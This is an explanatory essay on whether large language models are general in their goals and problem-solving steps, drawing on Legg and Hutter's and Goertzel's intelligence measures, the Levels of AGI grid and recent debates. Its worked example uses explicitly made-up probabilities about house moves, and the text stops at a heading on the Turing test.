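# Whether large language models are general in their goals and problem-solving steps, and how to judge it

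## What it means to call a language model general

A large language model is a computer program that takes text and produces more text to follow it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people use them to draft letters, find bugs in software, translate, and work through mathematics. Most earlier AI programs did one job each. This range of uses has revived an old question about whether these models have general intelligence, of roughly the kind people have, or a very large stock of separate skills. "General" can refer to the variety of goals a system can serve or to the variety of steps it can find on the way to a goal, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

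### Narrow AI and the term "AGI"

*Narrow AI* is a system built for one task or a fixed set of tasks. A chess program is the standard example. The best ones beat every human player but can't attempt a crossword, because they can represent only pieces, squares and moves. A medical expert system is slightly less narrow. Engineers interview specialists and turn their answers into if-then rules, which the program applies to a patient's symptoms and test results. It may cover many diseases, but it can't answer a question about the hospital bill, because none of its rules apply. A chatbot can respond to questions about the chess position, the symptoms and the bill without anyone rebuilding it between requests, though it will probably play worse chess than the chess program.

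For years, narrow AI was more respectable than general AI as a research subject. In *Modern Transformers are AGI, and Human-Level*, Demski (2024) recalls that when anyone talked about intelligence, his computer science professors in the 2000s would ask which task it was for. They accepted research on playing chess well or spotting cancer in medical scans, but not on intelligence in general. Demski, who works on AI safety, thinks this was a reaction to the 1990s, when the field's more ambitious goals had lost credibility.

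The term *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) came from people who disliked that attitude. Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* dates it to about 2002, when he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives, and the AI researcher Shane Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud had used the same words in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks. Goertzel and Pennachin disliked the existing term "strong AI" for two reasons. Its opposite, "weak AI", seemed a poor description of a system that played chess as well as IBM's Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

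AGI now usually means a system that can do most or all of the cognitive tasks humans can do, though authors set different thresholds. Goertzel had doubts about the word "general". He writes that no real system will ever be totally general, since each will be better at some kinds of problem than others, but that some systems are more general than others. If he is right, whether a system is general has no useful yes-or-no answer until someone specifies how general, and in what respect.

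### How developers make a language model

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They collect trillions of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model assign a probability to every possible next token. The training software then adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token a little more probable. After "The kettle has boiled, so I'll make the", for example, it makes "tea" more probable. This stage, called pre-training, takes most of the training time. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that pre-training and two short extensions of it took about 47 of 56 days, for a model with 32 billion weights and a first run of 5.5 trillion tokens. Developers don't choose a particular task at this stage. The text includes recipes, proofs, court judgments and quarrels, and a model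 must learn something about each to predict them all well.

It can be surprisingly easy to get a language model to apply what it has learned to a new task. Until about 2020, getting a model to do a new task well typically meant further training on thousands of examples of that task, sometimes hundreds of thousands. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead gave GPT-3, OpenAI's model of that year, a description of the task in the prompt, usually with ten to a hundred examples, without changing its weights. This is called *in-context learning*. For example, if a user defines a made-up word in the prompt and asks for a sentence that uses it, the model writes one. Performance rose with the number of examples, and large models gained more from them than small ones did.

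The term "in-context learning" may overstate what the model does. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task on the spot or recognises a pattern it met in training. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists several explanations that researchers have since proposed, including Bayesian inference, gradient descent and linear regression. The difference matters for any claim about generality, because a model that only recognises patterns can't handle tasks unlike anything in its training text.

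A model that has only been pre-trained is also hard to direct, because it continues text, and many things could plausibly follow a request. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 meant to fix this. In OpenAI's example, the prompt asks for an explanation of the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responds with similar requests, such as to explain gravity or the big bang to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable way to continue a list of exercises, but it is useless to the person asking. InstructGPT begins to explain that people went to the moon.

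*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, producing models called InstructGPT. A team of 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, they adjusted the first model to raise the scores the second model gave its outputs. This step used *reinforcement learning*, in which a system produces attempts, receives a score for each, and shifts towards what scored well. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. InstructGPT also followed instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions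 in languages other than English, though both were very rare in the material used for this additional training.

Instruction training used less than 2% of the computation and data of pre-training, and OpenAI describes it as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but users had trouble getting out of it. On that view, the training mainly increased the number of goals a person could set just by asking.

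### Training on problems with checkable answers

A *chain of thought* is the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) illustrates it with a problem about a boy who has five tennis balls and buys two more cans. The model writes down how many balls he started with, adds the number in the cans, and then gives the total. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that eight worked examples of this kind in the prompt were enough for PaLM, a Google model, to reach the highest accuracy then recorded on a set of mathematical word problems.

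Prompting of this sort asks for steps and takes whatever comes. Reinforcement learning can reward the steps that work. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in a fairly pure form in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It took a pre-trained model, skipped the human demonstrations, and set it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. An attempt earned reward for a correct final answer and for keeping to a simple format, and nothing in the reward concerned the route. The training software then compared each attempt with its siblings, by the formula

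A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where r is the attempt's own reward and A the strength of the push towards or away from it. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts are right, that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and that all keep to the format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a push of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, no attempt stands out and the question teaches nothing. The method therefore needs problems that the model already solves now and then.

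On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its chains of thought grew longer, though nobody had asked for length. The model began to check earlier lines and try second approaches, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. A language model with this further training is called a *reasoning model*. When asked for the roots of an equation, it may write pages of trial and correction before giving a one-line answer.

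The gains are uneven. Ettinger and colleagues built a family of models whose flagship, a reasoning model, scores 80.6% on the same AIME problems. An instruction-trained predecessor of equal size scored 4.6%. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, the flagship scores 30.9% and the predecessor 37.2%. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in more than their final training, but this is the pattern one would expect if the new training mainly improved work that takes many steps.

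Developers no longer keep these stages in strict order. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six models. For the largest, the team mixed records of software agents at work into the later part of prediction training. It then ran reinforcement learning separately in five domains, merged the five resulting models into one, and finished with another round of demonstrations, partly to fix the merged model's trouble with unfamiliar harnesses. A *harness* is the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test. For example, a harness might run the model's code and return the error message, so that the model can try to fix a bug it would otherwise leave in. A test score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and a low score may be due to either.

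*Contamination*, the presence of test problems or close copies of them in the training data, can also make a score misleading. If the data includes an exam question with its solution, a model may answer that question correctly just by recalling the solution. *K2-Horizon* reports searching its training text for overlap with the tests whose results it would report, and removing 88,625 documents. Matching documents made up no more than 0.026% of any dataset. The search looked for runs of matching words, so it would miss paraphrased or translated problems, as the paper acknowledges. Contamination especially weakens evidence about problem-solving steps, because a model that has seen a solution does not need to work one out.

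### Two questions about a move to another city

Suppose someone has to move to another city and asks for help with the plan.

People want different things from a move. One person wants the cheapest move possible. Another will pay more to live within ten minutes of a sick parent, a third has to arrive before the school term starts, and a fourth cares mainly about getting a piano there undamaged. A removal company's price calculator serves the first of these and ignores the rest. The question about goals is how many such ends, including strange ones and ones that pull against each other, a person can give the system and have it achieve. (One can also ask which ends it could set for itself.)

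A system is general in its problem-solving steps if it can find and combine alternatives when the usual steps toward a goal fail. Someone moving to a new city would usually find a flat online, view it, sign the lease and book a van. But the landlord may want a local guarantor when the newcomer knows nobody there. Someone resourceful might offer several months' rent in advance, ask the new employer for a letter, or take a short sublet and look for a flat from inside the city. These alternatives can affect the other steps. The sublet, for example, means putting the furniture in storage, which changes where and when the van is needed.

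A satellite navigation device is general in its steps, within road navigation, but not in its goals. It can find a way around almost any closed road, but its only goal is to reach an address. A website with a checklist for every kind of house move has the opposite strengths. It covers many goals, such as moving on a small budget, moving around school terms or moving a piano, but each checklist works only if nothing unusual happens, because the steps stay the same even when, for example, the landlord refuses to grant the lease.

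Actual models have shown milder versions of both. DeepSeek's first model trained purely on checkable problems was strong at mathematics and code, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports limited performance in writing and in answering open-ended factual questions, and the company added other training to fix this. GPT-3 showed the opposite pattern. It could translate, answer trivia and write news stories that readers had difficulty distinguishing from human work, but Brown and colleagues found that it did poorly on some tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

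Whether a system is general in its goals depends partly on whether it is general in its problem-solving steps. A goal counts only if the system achieves it, and some goals have no standard method, so a system with few kinds of problem-solving steps will eventually meet goals it can't achieve. This failure may stay hidden for a long time if most requests are routine. Stating either question precisely enough to test requires a formal criterion.

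According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, some prominent computer scientists think language models have already achieved AGI. Demski agrees, arguing that the term was coined to contrast with narrow AI and that these models are plainly not narrow. Critics reply that doing many kinds of tasks is not the same as reasoning in a general way. They can accept much of the variety in the models' goals and still deny that the models' problem-solving steps are varied. Others dispute the definition and would reserve the term for a system that could learn any job a person can. People who agree on the definition may still disagree about the evidence, especially about how much of a model's success on a test comes from working out the problem and how much from having seen something similar before.

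## Stating a criterion for goals and for steps

A demanding but natural criterion for general intelligence is that a system's goals and practical steps both vary as widely as people's do. The two halves of this criterion seem to appear only separately in the literature. Goertzel (2023) gives the half about goals in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, where he says AI researchers broadly agree that general intelligence involves achieving many kinds of goals in many kinds of settings. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, quote the AI researcher Murray Shanahan's definition, which adds the comparison with people: an AGI can "learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human".

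Nobody seems to have stated the criterion for steps as plainly. Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, comes close in another definition that Morris and colleagues quote, where he asks for "resourcefulness" comparable to a human's. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) describes a 2002 proposal by Masum, Christensen and Oppacher to rate AI systems on tasks that allow several qualitatively different strategies.

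*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates generality with two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on the routes she knows, but she is in trouble when she has to drive somewhere new. Beth can find her way there, and she can also work out how to avoid rush-hour traffic.

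A short comment by Will Conner nearly combines a criterion for goals with one for steps. Responding to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post about a recent article on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, he suggests that a generally intelligent system must transfer knowledge across domains, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. He doesn't say how wide a range this must cover, and he adds a separate requirement that the goals be the system's own.

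The criterion also needs a rule for counting goals and sets of steps. A useful one is to count two goals as different when a plan for one would be little help with the other, and two sets of steps as different when an obstacle that blocks one leaves the other possible. By this rule, a satellite navigation device that can plan routes to millions of addresses serves roughly one goal rather than millions. For someone looking for housing, offering several months' rent in advance and taking a short sublet are different steps, because they could still take the sublet if a landlord refused the money.

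### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter summed up what psychologists' definitions of intelligence have in common: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned this definition into a formula.

In Legg and Hutter's set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good player will eventually notice and change the guess. The rewards define the goal, so nobody has to explain it to the agent. Legg and Hutter wanted this because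 explaining a goal requires language, and they didn't want to assume that every agent has it.

The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

where

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions;
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward;
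- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1;
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1;
- K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer;
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with each extra bit in the program that describes the environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 12 bits has a weight of 1/4,096. Some weighting is necessary because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data is the best. They point out that intelligence tests already require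 this principle. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits those numbers and gives 58.

The chess computer Deep Blue does badly on this measure. It collects nearly all the reward available in chess, but chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter argue that a very simple learning program would score higher. The program keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, takes that action 90% of the time, and otherwise acts at random. It would play chess very badly, but it would learn something in almost every environment with any regularity.

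Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this and say they are offering a definition, which later tests could approximate. The choice of weights is a more serious difficulty, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for them. Legg and Hutter also concede that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses. If they are right, Υ can't be used to judge whether a system's goals vary as widely as human goals do.

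### Goertzel's measure and a toy case

Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, generalises the formula so that goals and environments have separate weights, and lets the user choose both. He calls the result *pragmatic general intelligence*:

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, |T|) × V(π, μ, g, T), summed over environments μ, goals g and time intervals T

π and μ mean the same as before, and g is a goal, a function that assigns a reward to any history of events. The weight ν(μ) (nu) sets how much environment μ counts, and γ(g, μ) (gamma) sets how much goal g counts in that environment. T is a period of time and |T| is its length. τ (tau) is 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over a period of that length, and 0 otherwise. For example, τ is 0 if the goal is to move house and the period is one minute. V is π's expected reward when it has goal g in environment μ during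 T.

*Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) compares Legg and Hutter's wording with Goertzel's phrase "complex goals in complex environments" and concludes that the two agree in their foundations. The ideas may agree, but the scores can still rank the same systems differently.

Suppose two systems help people move house in two cities. In the easy city, the usual steps work. In the awkward city, landlords want a local guarantor and the van companies have no vans. The three goals are to move as cheaply as possible, to arrive before the school term starts, and to get a piano there undamaged. Each number below is a made-up probability that the system achieves the goal.

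| Goal | System A, easy city | System A, awkward city | System B, easy city | System B, awkward city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest move | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Arrive before term | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Piano undamaged | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

System A is good at all three goals but depends on the usual steps. System B works around obstacles but is good at only one of the goals. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and we judge each goal once, over a sensible period.

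If the three goals count equally, A averages 0.9 in the easy city and 0.2 in the awkward one, and B averages 0.5 in both. With a weight of 0.8 on the easy city and 0.2 on the awkward one, A scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 and B scores 0.5. If the two weights are swapped, A scores 0.34 and B still scores 0.5. Changing the goal weights can also reverse the ranking. If the easy city again has a weight of 0.8, but the cheapest move has a weight of 0.9 and the other two goals have 0.05 each, A still scores 0.76 and B scores 0.84.

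In Legg and Hutter's version, each combination of goal and city is one environment, which makes six. Suppose describing the awkward city takes two more bits than describing the easy one. The awkward city then gets a quarter of the easy city's weight, the same ratio as 0.2 to 0.8, and A wins if the goals are equally simple. This is a weak reason to prefer A, because the length of a program has little to do with how often landlords ask for guarantors. Using a different reference computer can also change K by a constant, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small, but even a small constant could be larger than two bits.

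To measure a human range of goals, it seems better to take the weights from human life, as Goertzel's formula allows. The judge then has to decide whose life to use. An immigrant with no local contacts may see little besides the awkward city, which someone whose employer pays for the move may never see. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) raises this problem about AGI research in general, where writers call a range of tasks "useful" without explaining for whom.

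Goertzel also defines *intellectual breadth*, which uses entropy to measure how evenly a system's success is spread over goals and environments. If both cities and all three goals count equally, and the systems use equal resources, A's breadth is about 2.27 bits and B's about 2.23, so the measure hardly separates them. A third system with a 0.1 chance of success in all six cases would have the highest possible breadth, about 2.58 bits, because its success, though low, is spread evenly. Goertzel notes that breadth is largely independent of how well a system performs. A judge therefore needs to set a minimum level of performance for a goal to count towards the variety.

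### Why the steps need a separate test

These formulas score the goals a system achieves but have no term for the variety of its steps. Suppose the makers of System C foresaw every situation that could arise in either city and stored the reply System B would give in each. C would get the same score as B without working anything out.

The philosopher Ned Block used an imaginary machine of this kind, a huge table of questions and answers, to object to the Turing test, which a machine passes if its conversation seems human. Legg and Hutter answer that they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it succeeds across a huge range of environments. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher who commented on Daily Nous, thinks that no one would call the table at all intelligent, and that what we know about how a system produces its answers is proper evidence about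 its intelligence.

Someone who agrees with Legg and Hutter about what finally matters may still need to know about the steps, because, as they note, any real test can cover only a finite sample of environments. Someone who knew V for every environment would not need the steps to predict what the system can achieve, but a judge has only the sample and must guess about the rest. Because their steps differ, Beth's success on five errands is good evidence that she will manage a sixth, while Alice's success on the same five is not.

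Another version of Goertzel's measure helps a little with this by dividing each term by the computing resources the agent uses, with time, memory and energy combined into one number. A gigantic table would score very low because of the memory it needs. Kenny Easwaran, another philosopher commenting on Daily Nous, similarly suggests that a universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other computer, could be much less intelligent than the machine it imitates because it is usually much slower. However, dividing by resources accounts for how much the steps use and not how many kinds of steps there are, so a routine that uses few resources and always does the same thing will do very well wherever that thing works.

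A better test of the steps uses environments that block the usual ones. The awkward city does this in the toy case, and A's drop from 0.9 to 0.2 shows how much it depended on the standard plan. Legg and Hutter remark that Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to Deep Blue, would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. The obstacle should be one the system's makers didn't anticipate, because otherwise they could have stored the answer in advance.

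### Which people, and with what equipment

"As widely as human ones" doesn't specify which humans, how skilled they are, or what tools and materials they can use. Morris and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, offer one set of answers in a grid called "Levels of AGI". Its rows are levels of performance, and its columns separate narrow systems from general ones. The examples date from 2023.

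| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | | Calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None yet |

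The higher levels are Virtuoso and Superhuman. "General" means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. A system is at a given level if it performs at that level on most of these tasks. The language models of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so they counted as Emerging AGI. This judgement was about the first generation of chatbots and is weak evidence about current ones.

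The percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question, so Morris and colleagues would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. This standard is very demanding when applied across many tasks. A good solicitor who has never programmed is far below the median programmer, and probably far below the median translator, tax adviser or radiologist too. No individual human is a Competent AGI if most of the tasks are specialised, but nearly everyone is if most are everyday tasks, such as following a story or planning a week. Morris and colleagues themselves criticise an earlier definition for leaving open "what tasks?" and "which people?", and they say that firm classifications will have to wait for a standard set of tasks.

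The solicitor example also shows that it matters whether a system is compared with one person or with all of humanity. People fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than whales, as *If Anyone Builds It* points out, but they do so in machines that no one person could design and build from scratch. A system could match a particular solicitor and still be useless to a farmer, so one person is too low a standard for goals. Humanity as a whole is too high a standard because no individual could meet it. A reasonable compromise is the range of things an ordinary person could learn to do given time, which is close to what Shanahan's definition requires. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) also takes human tasks as the reference but measures how efficiently a system learns.

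Goertzel thinks the comparison with individuals is misleading for language models. He wrote in 2023 that their scope is broader than any individual mind's but limited to tasks that people have already demonstrated on the internet. Humanity keeps adding tasks that nobody could do a century ago. His view of those particular models is out of date, but the distinction is still useful because a system could have a wider range than any one person today and still be unable to extend it.

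Tools raise a similar problem. Maudlin suggests that the human in the comparison should have no phone, because a person who looks up the answers hasn't shown much intelligence. But people normally work with phones, books and calculators, and choosing the right one is itself a step. Goertzel would still class a language model that uses a program such as Wolfram Alpha, which does mathematics, as a language model if it mainly directs the other parts. This rule seems fair, as long as the people in the comparison get the same tools. It also explains the odd entry at Level 0, Mechanical Turk, a website that passes small tasks to human workers. The website can serve an enormous variety of goals, but the workers find the steps.

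Authors differ most on how much weakness to allow. Goertzel prefers the term *human-capable AGI*, for a system at least as good as people in each major aspect of human intelligence. A system might reach the 60th percentile of skilled adults on nine tasks in ten but be near the bottom on the rest, all of which involve remembering what happened last week. It would count as a Competent AGI on the grid, where the standard applies only to most tasks, but would fail Goertzel's definition if memory is a major aspect. The criterion at the head of this section concerns variety, so it requires minimum competence rather than parity with people, just as someone who loses most chess games can still play chess. But the minimum has to be high enough that a person with the goal would say the system had achieved it, which they would not say of a travel plan that includes a nonexistent train.

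The grid measures breadth more crudely than performance. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised it for classing systems as either narrow or general, with nothing in between. They propose five levels of generality, the highest of which covers every human cognitive task in every domain. These levels make it easier to place a system that can do many jobs but far from all of them. However, they don't help to judge whether a system's steps are general. Morris and colleagues deliberately define AGI by what a system can do, not how it does it, so System B and its imitator C would be in the same cell.

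### Whether bodily tasks belong to the human range

People also cook, sew, repair roofs and play the piano. A language model without a robot body can't do any of these, so if they count, its goals don't vary as widely as people's.

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current models are generally intelligent and that requiring a body for intelligence is anthropocentric. They say people would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this did not make him less intelligent.

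Daniel Story replied on Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues had defined AGI by reference to human beings, as "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". He counts motor control among the core human cognitive abilities, so the alien on the radio may be intelligent but doesn't have AGI by that definition. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the same article, also criticizes it for switching between general intelligence and AGI.

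Story is right that the charge of anthropocentrism can't settle the matter, because anyone who takes the human range as the standard has chosen an anthropocentric standard and can't drop it when it becomes inconvenient. Humans are the only example of general intelligence available for study, so *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) usefully proposes asking of any human trait whether every general intelligence would need it or humans merely happen to have it. The alien and the brain in the vat are evidence that intelligence as such doesn't require a body, but they are not evidence about what belongs to the human range.

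Chen and colleagues can reply that their definition covers only *cognitive* tasks. Morris and colleagues use "cognitive" to mean non-physical, and they treat physical ability as something that adds to a system's generality but isn't required for AGI. This part of the dispute is partly about what "cognitive" means, because Story's objection fails on that usage but succeeds if controlling one's hands is a cognitive task, as many psychologists would say it is.

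Conner objects that people who ask for embodiment don't usually care about human bodies, and that many of them are happy to call some molluscs intelligent. As he understands their view, general intelligence requires receiving feedback from an environment and adapting to it. He adds that Hawking is a poor example, since he had a body and acted on his own initiative all his life. Morris and colleagues similarly allow that a system may need experience of the physical world to learn what some non-physical tasks require.

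This worry is about steps, and we can test it without building a robot. One of the tasks Marcus has proposed for AGI is to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Part of that is lifting pans and chopping onions. The other part is noticing that the sauce is about to burn, finding out that there is no cream, and deciding what to use instead. A person who can't move her arms could do this second part by watching and telling a helper what to do. A model with a camera and the same helper could try it too. Since the helper does the physical work, a model that can't recover when the cream is missing has failed at finding steps.

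It therefore makes sense to leave manual skill out of the comparison but keep the perception, planning and improvisation that physical work involves. This excludes some real human goals. Someone who wants to play a sonata, for example, wants to play it herself, not tell a helper which keys to press. A model that passed every other test would have as wide a range of non-physical goals as humans do, and anyone who calls it general should say that physical goals are excluded.

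## Weighing the arguments that current models already qualify

Some researchers think that language models already meet a reasonable standard for general intelligence. Three of their arguments use different standards: the number of ways in which a system is general, the contrast with narrow AI, and the kind of evidence that would convince us that a person is generally intelligent. An argument can succeed by its own standard without showing whether a model's problem-solving steps are as varied as its goals.

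### Five kinds of generality

The broadest claim is that of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 essay. Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig is a computer scientist at Stanford. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A narrow system performs a fixed set of tasks for which engineers trained it, while a general system also performs tasks they never envisaged.
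2. Current language models are general in five ways: topics, tasks, modalities (text, images, sound and so on), languages, and instructability, which means learning a task from the prompt.
3. These are the most important parts of AGI.
4. Therefore current language models are AGI, though flawed.

The five kinds overlap a lot. Under the counting rule adopted earlier, extra topics and languages add fewer goals than they seem to, because a model that can summarise an article about bees can use much the same plan for an article about tax or one in French. Most of the variety must therefore come from tasks and instructability.

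The strongest argument is instructability. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say that in-context learning extends a model's range from anything in its training text to anything a person can describe. One of their examples is a prompt containing a definition of "equiantonyms", opposites with the same number of letters, and a request for some. "Large" and "small" are one such pair. A model that finds these pairs has combined two familiar operations, recalling opposites and comparing lengths, in an unfamiliar way. That is some evidence of generality in problem-solving steps, but the chain of steps is very short. The model may also just be recognising a pattern from its training, as it may in any in-context learning.

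The essay compares these models with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but its programmers could combine instructions in sequences, loops and conditional branches, which they couldn't do on earlier machines such as the Differential Analyzer. The analogy is a good one, but it concerns generality in problem-solving steps. ENIAC was general because of how its operations combined, and the long list of topics and languages a language model can handle doesn't show that it can combine its operations as freely.

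Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also limit their claim to tasks with "quantifiable performance". They say models are competent at nearly any such information task that people can do and that can be posed and answered in language. Helping a friend decide whether to leave a marriage is something people can do in language, but how well they do it probably can't be quantified. Developers also find it easiest to train models on tasks with checkable answers, so models are likely to do best on the tasks that can be scored. High scores on those tasks are therefore weak evidence of competence at other tasks.

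The essay's line between narrow and general has also become harder to apply. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig count even a system trained on many tasks at once as narrow, because engineers chose the tasks. In 2023, engineers plausibly hadn't planned for most of what people asked chatbots to do. Developers have since trained models directly on more of those tasks. K2-Horizon's developers, for example, ran reinforcement learning in five separate domains. Today's models program much better than those of 2023, but their skill is weaker evidence of generality than the same skill would have been then, because more of it comes from training on programming.

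The essay's models could already write stories, translate, summarise and explain, so the argument supports the claim about goals well, at least for tasks that involve only information. Its support for the claim about steps consists of little more than short examples such as the equiantonyms.

### Demski's argument from narrowness

Demski's 2024 argument needs a lower level of performance:

1. A narrow system can do only the task, or fixed set of tasks, for which its makers built it.
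2. Current language models have middling competence at tasks nobody trained them to do.
3. So current language models aren't narrow.
4. People coined the term "AGI" for AI that isn't narrow, and it demanded nothing more.
5. Therefore current language models are AGI.

Goertzel's account of how he and his friends chose the term partly supports the premise about its meaning, since they wanted a contrast with narrow AI, but "nothing more" is too strong. In their 2007 book, Goertzel and Pennachin loosely described AGI as systems with some self-understanding and self-control that could solve varied problems and learn to solve ones they hadn't known about when they were created. Two years earlier Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, had said that human-level AI would mean machines could automate most of the tasks people do for pay. Demski can fairly answer that there was never one agreed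 definition, as Goertzel and Pennachin admitted, but then the history can't show that his definition is right either.

Even on Demski's definition, "not narrow" covers a very wide range. A dog isn't narrow, because it can learn to herd sheep, find drugs and open doors, but it can't learn accounting. Knowing that a model isn't narrow is therefore not enough to judge whether its goals vary as widely as human goals. That also requires knowing how far from narrow it is.

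The claim that nobody trained the models on these tasks is plausible for many odd requests, but it is hard to check for any particular one because the training text contains so much. For example, InstructGPT's success with instructions about computer code suggests that its ability to follow instructions extended beyond the examples in its additional training, but its pre-training text had already included a great deal of code.

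Middling competence is a sensible standard for goals, but it can be misleading for steps. In the earlier toy case, System A succeeds 55% of the time and System B 50% over equal numbers of easy and awkward moves. Both look middling, and the averages don't show that A depends almost entirely on the standard plan while B works around obstacles. Demski's argument therefore supports the claim about goals, though it leaves the extent vague, and it isn't evidence either way about steps.

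### The three tiers in the Nature comment

Chen and colleagues set a higher standard in February 2026. Their argument can be put this way:

1. People are the clearest examples of general intelligence, and we recognise it in them from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads.
2. We should judge machines on the same kind of evidence.
3. Current language models show abilities across many domains and strong performance within them, at a level that would convince us about a person.
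4. General intelligence is the best explanation of this performance.
5. Therefore current language models are generally intelligent.

This is an inference to the best explanation, like a doctor diagnosing measles from a rash and a fever. In the passages that Daily Nous quotes, the four researchers say that no single test is decisive and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but they think we can still recognise clear cases. A pocket calculator, for example, isn't generally intelligent however well it multiplies.

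Chen and his co-authors sort the evidence into three tiers, according to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, problem-solving at PhD level in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and his co-authors hold that current models meet the standards of the first two tiers, and that the third is unnecessary because few people would meet it.

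The expert tier mixes very different kinds of evidence. Olympiad results are probably the best evidence about steps in any of the three arguments, because the organisers set new problems each year and a contestant who can't find an approach earns almost no marks for knowing the subject. But a system that finds varied steps in mathematics may, like the satellite navigation device, be unable to do anything else. Practical reasoning would be better evidence of whether the ability extends to other goals, but it is much harder to score.

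### What the Turing test measured

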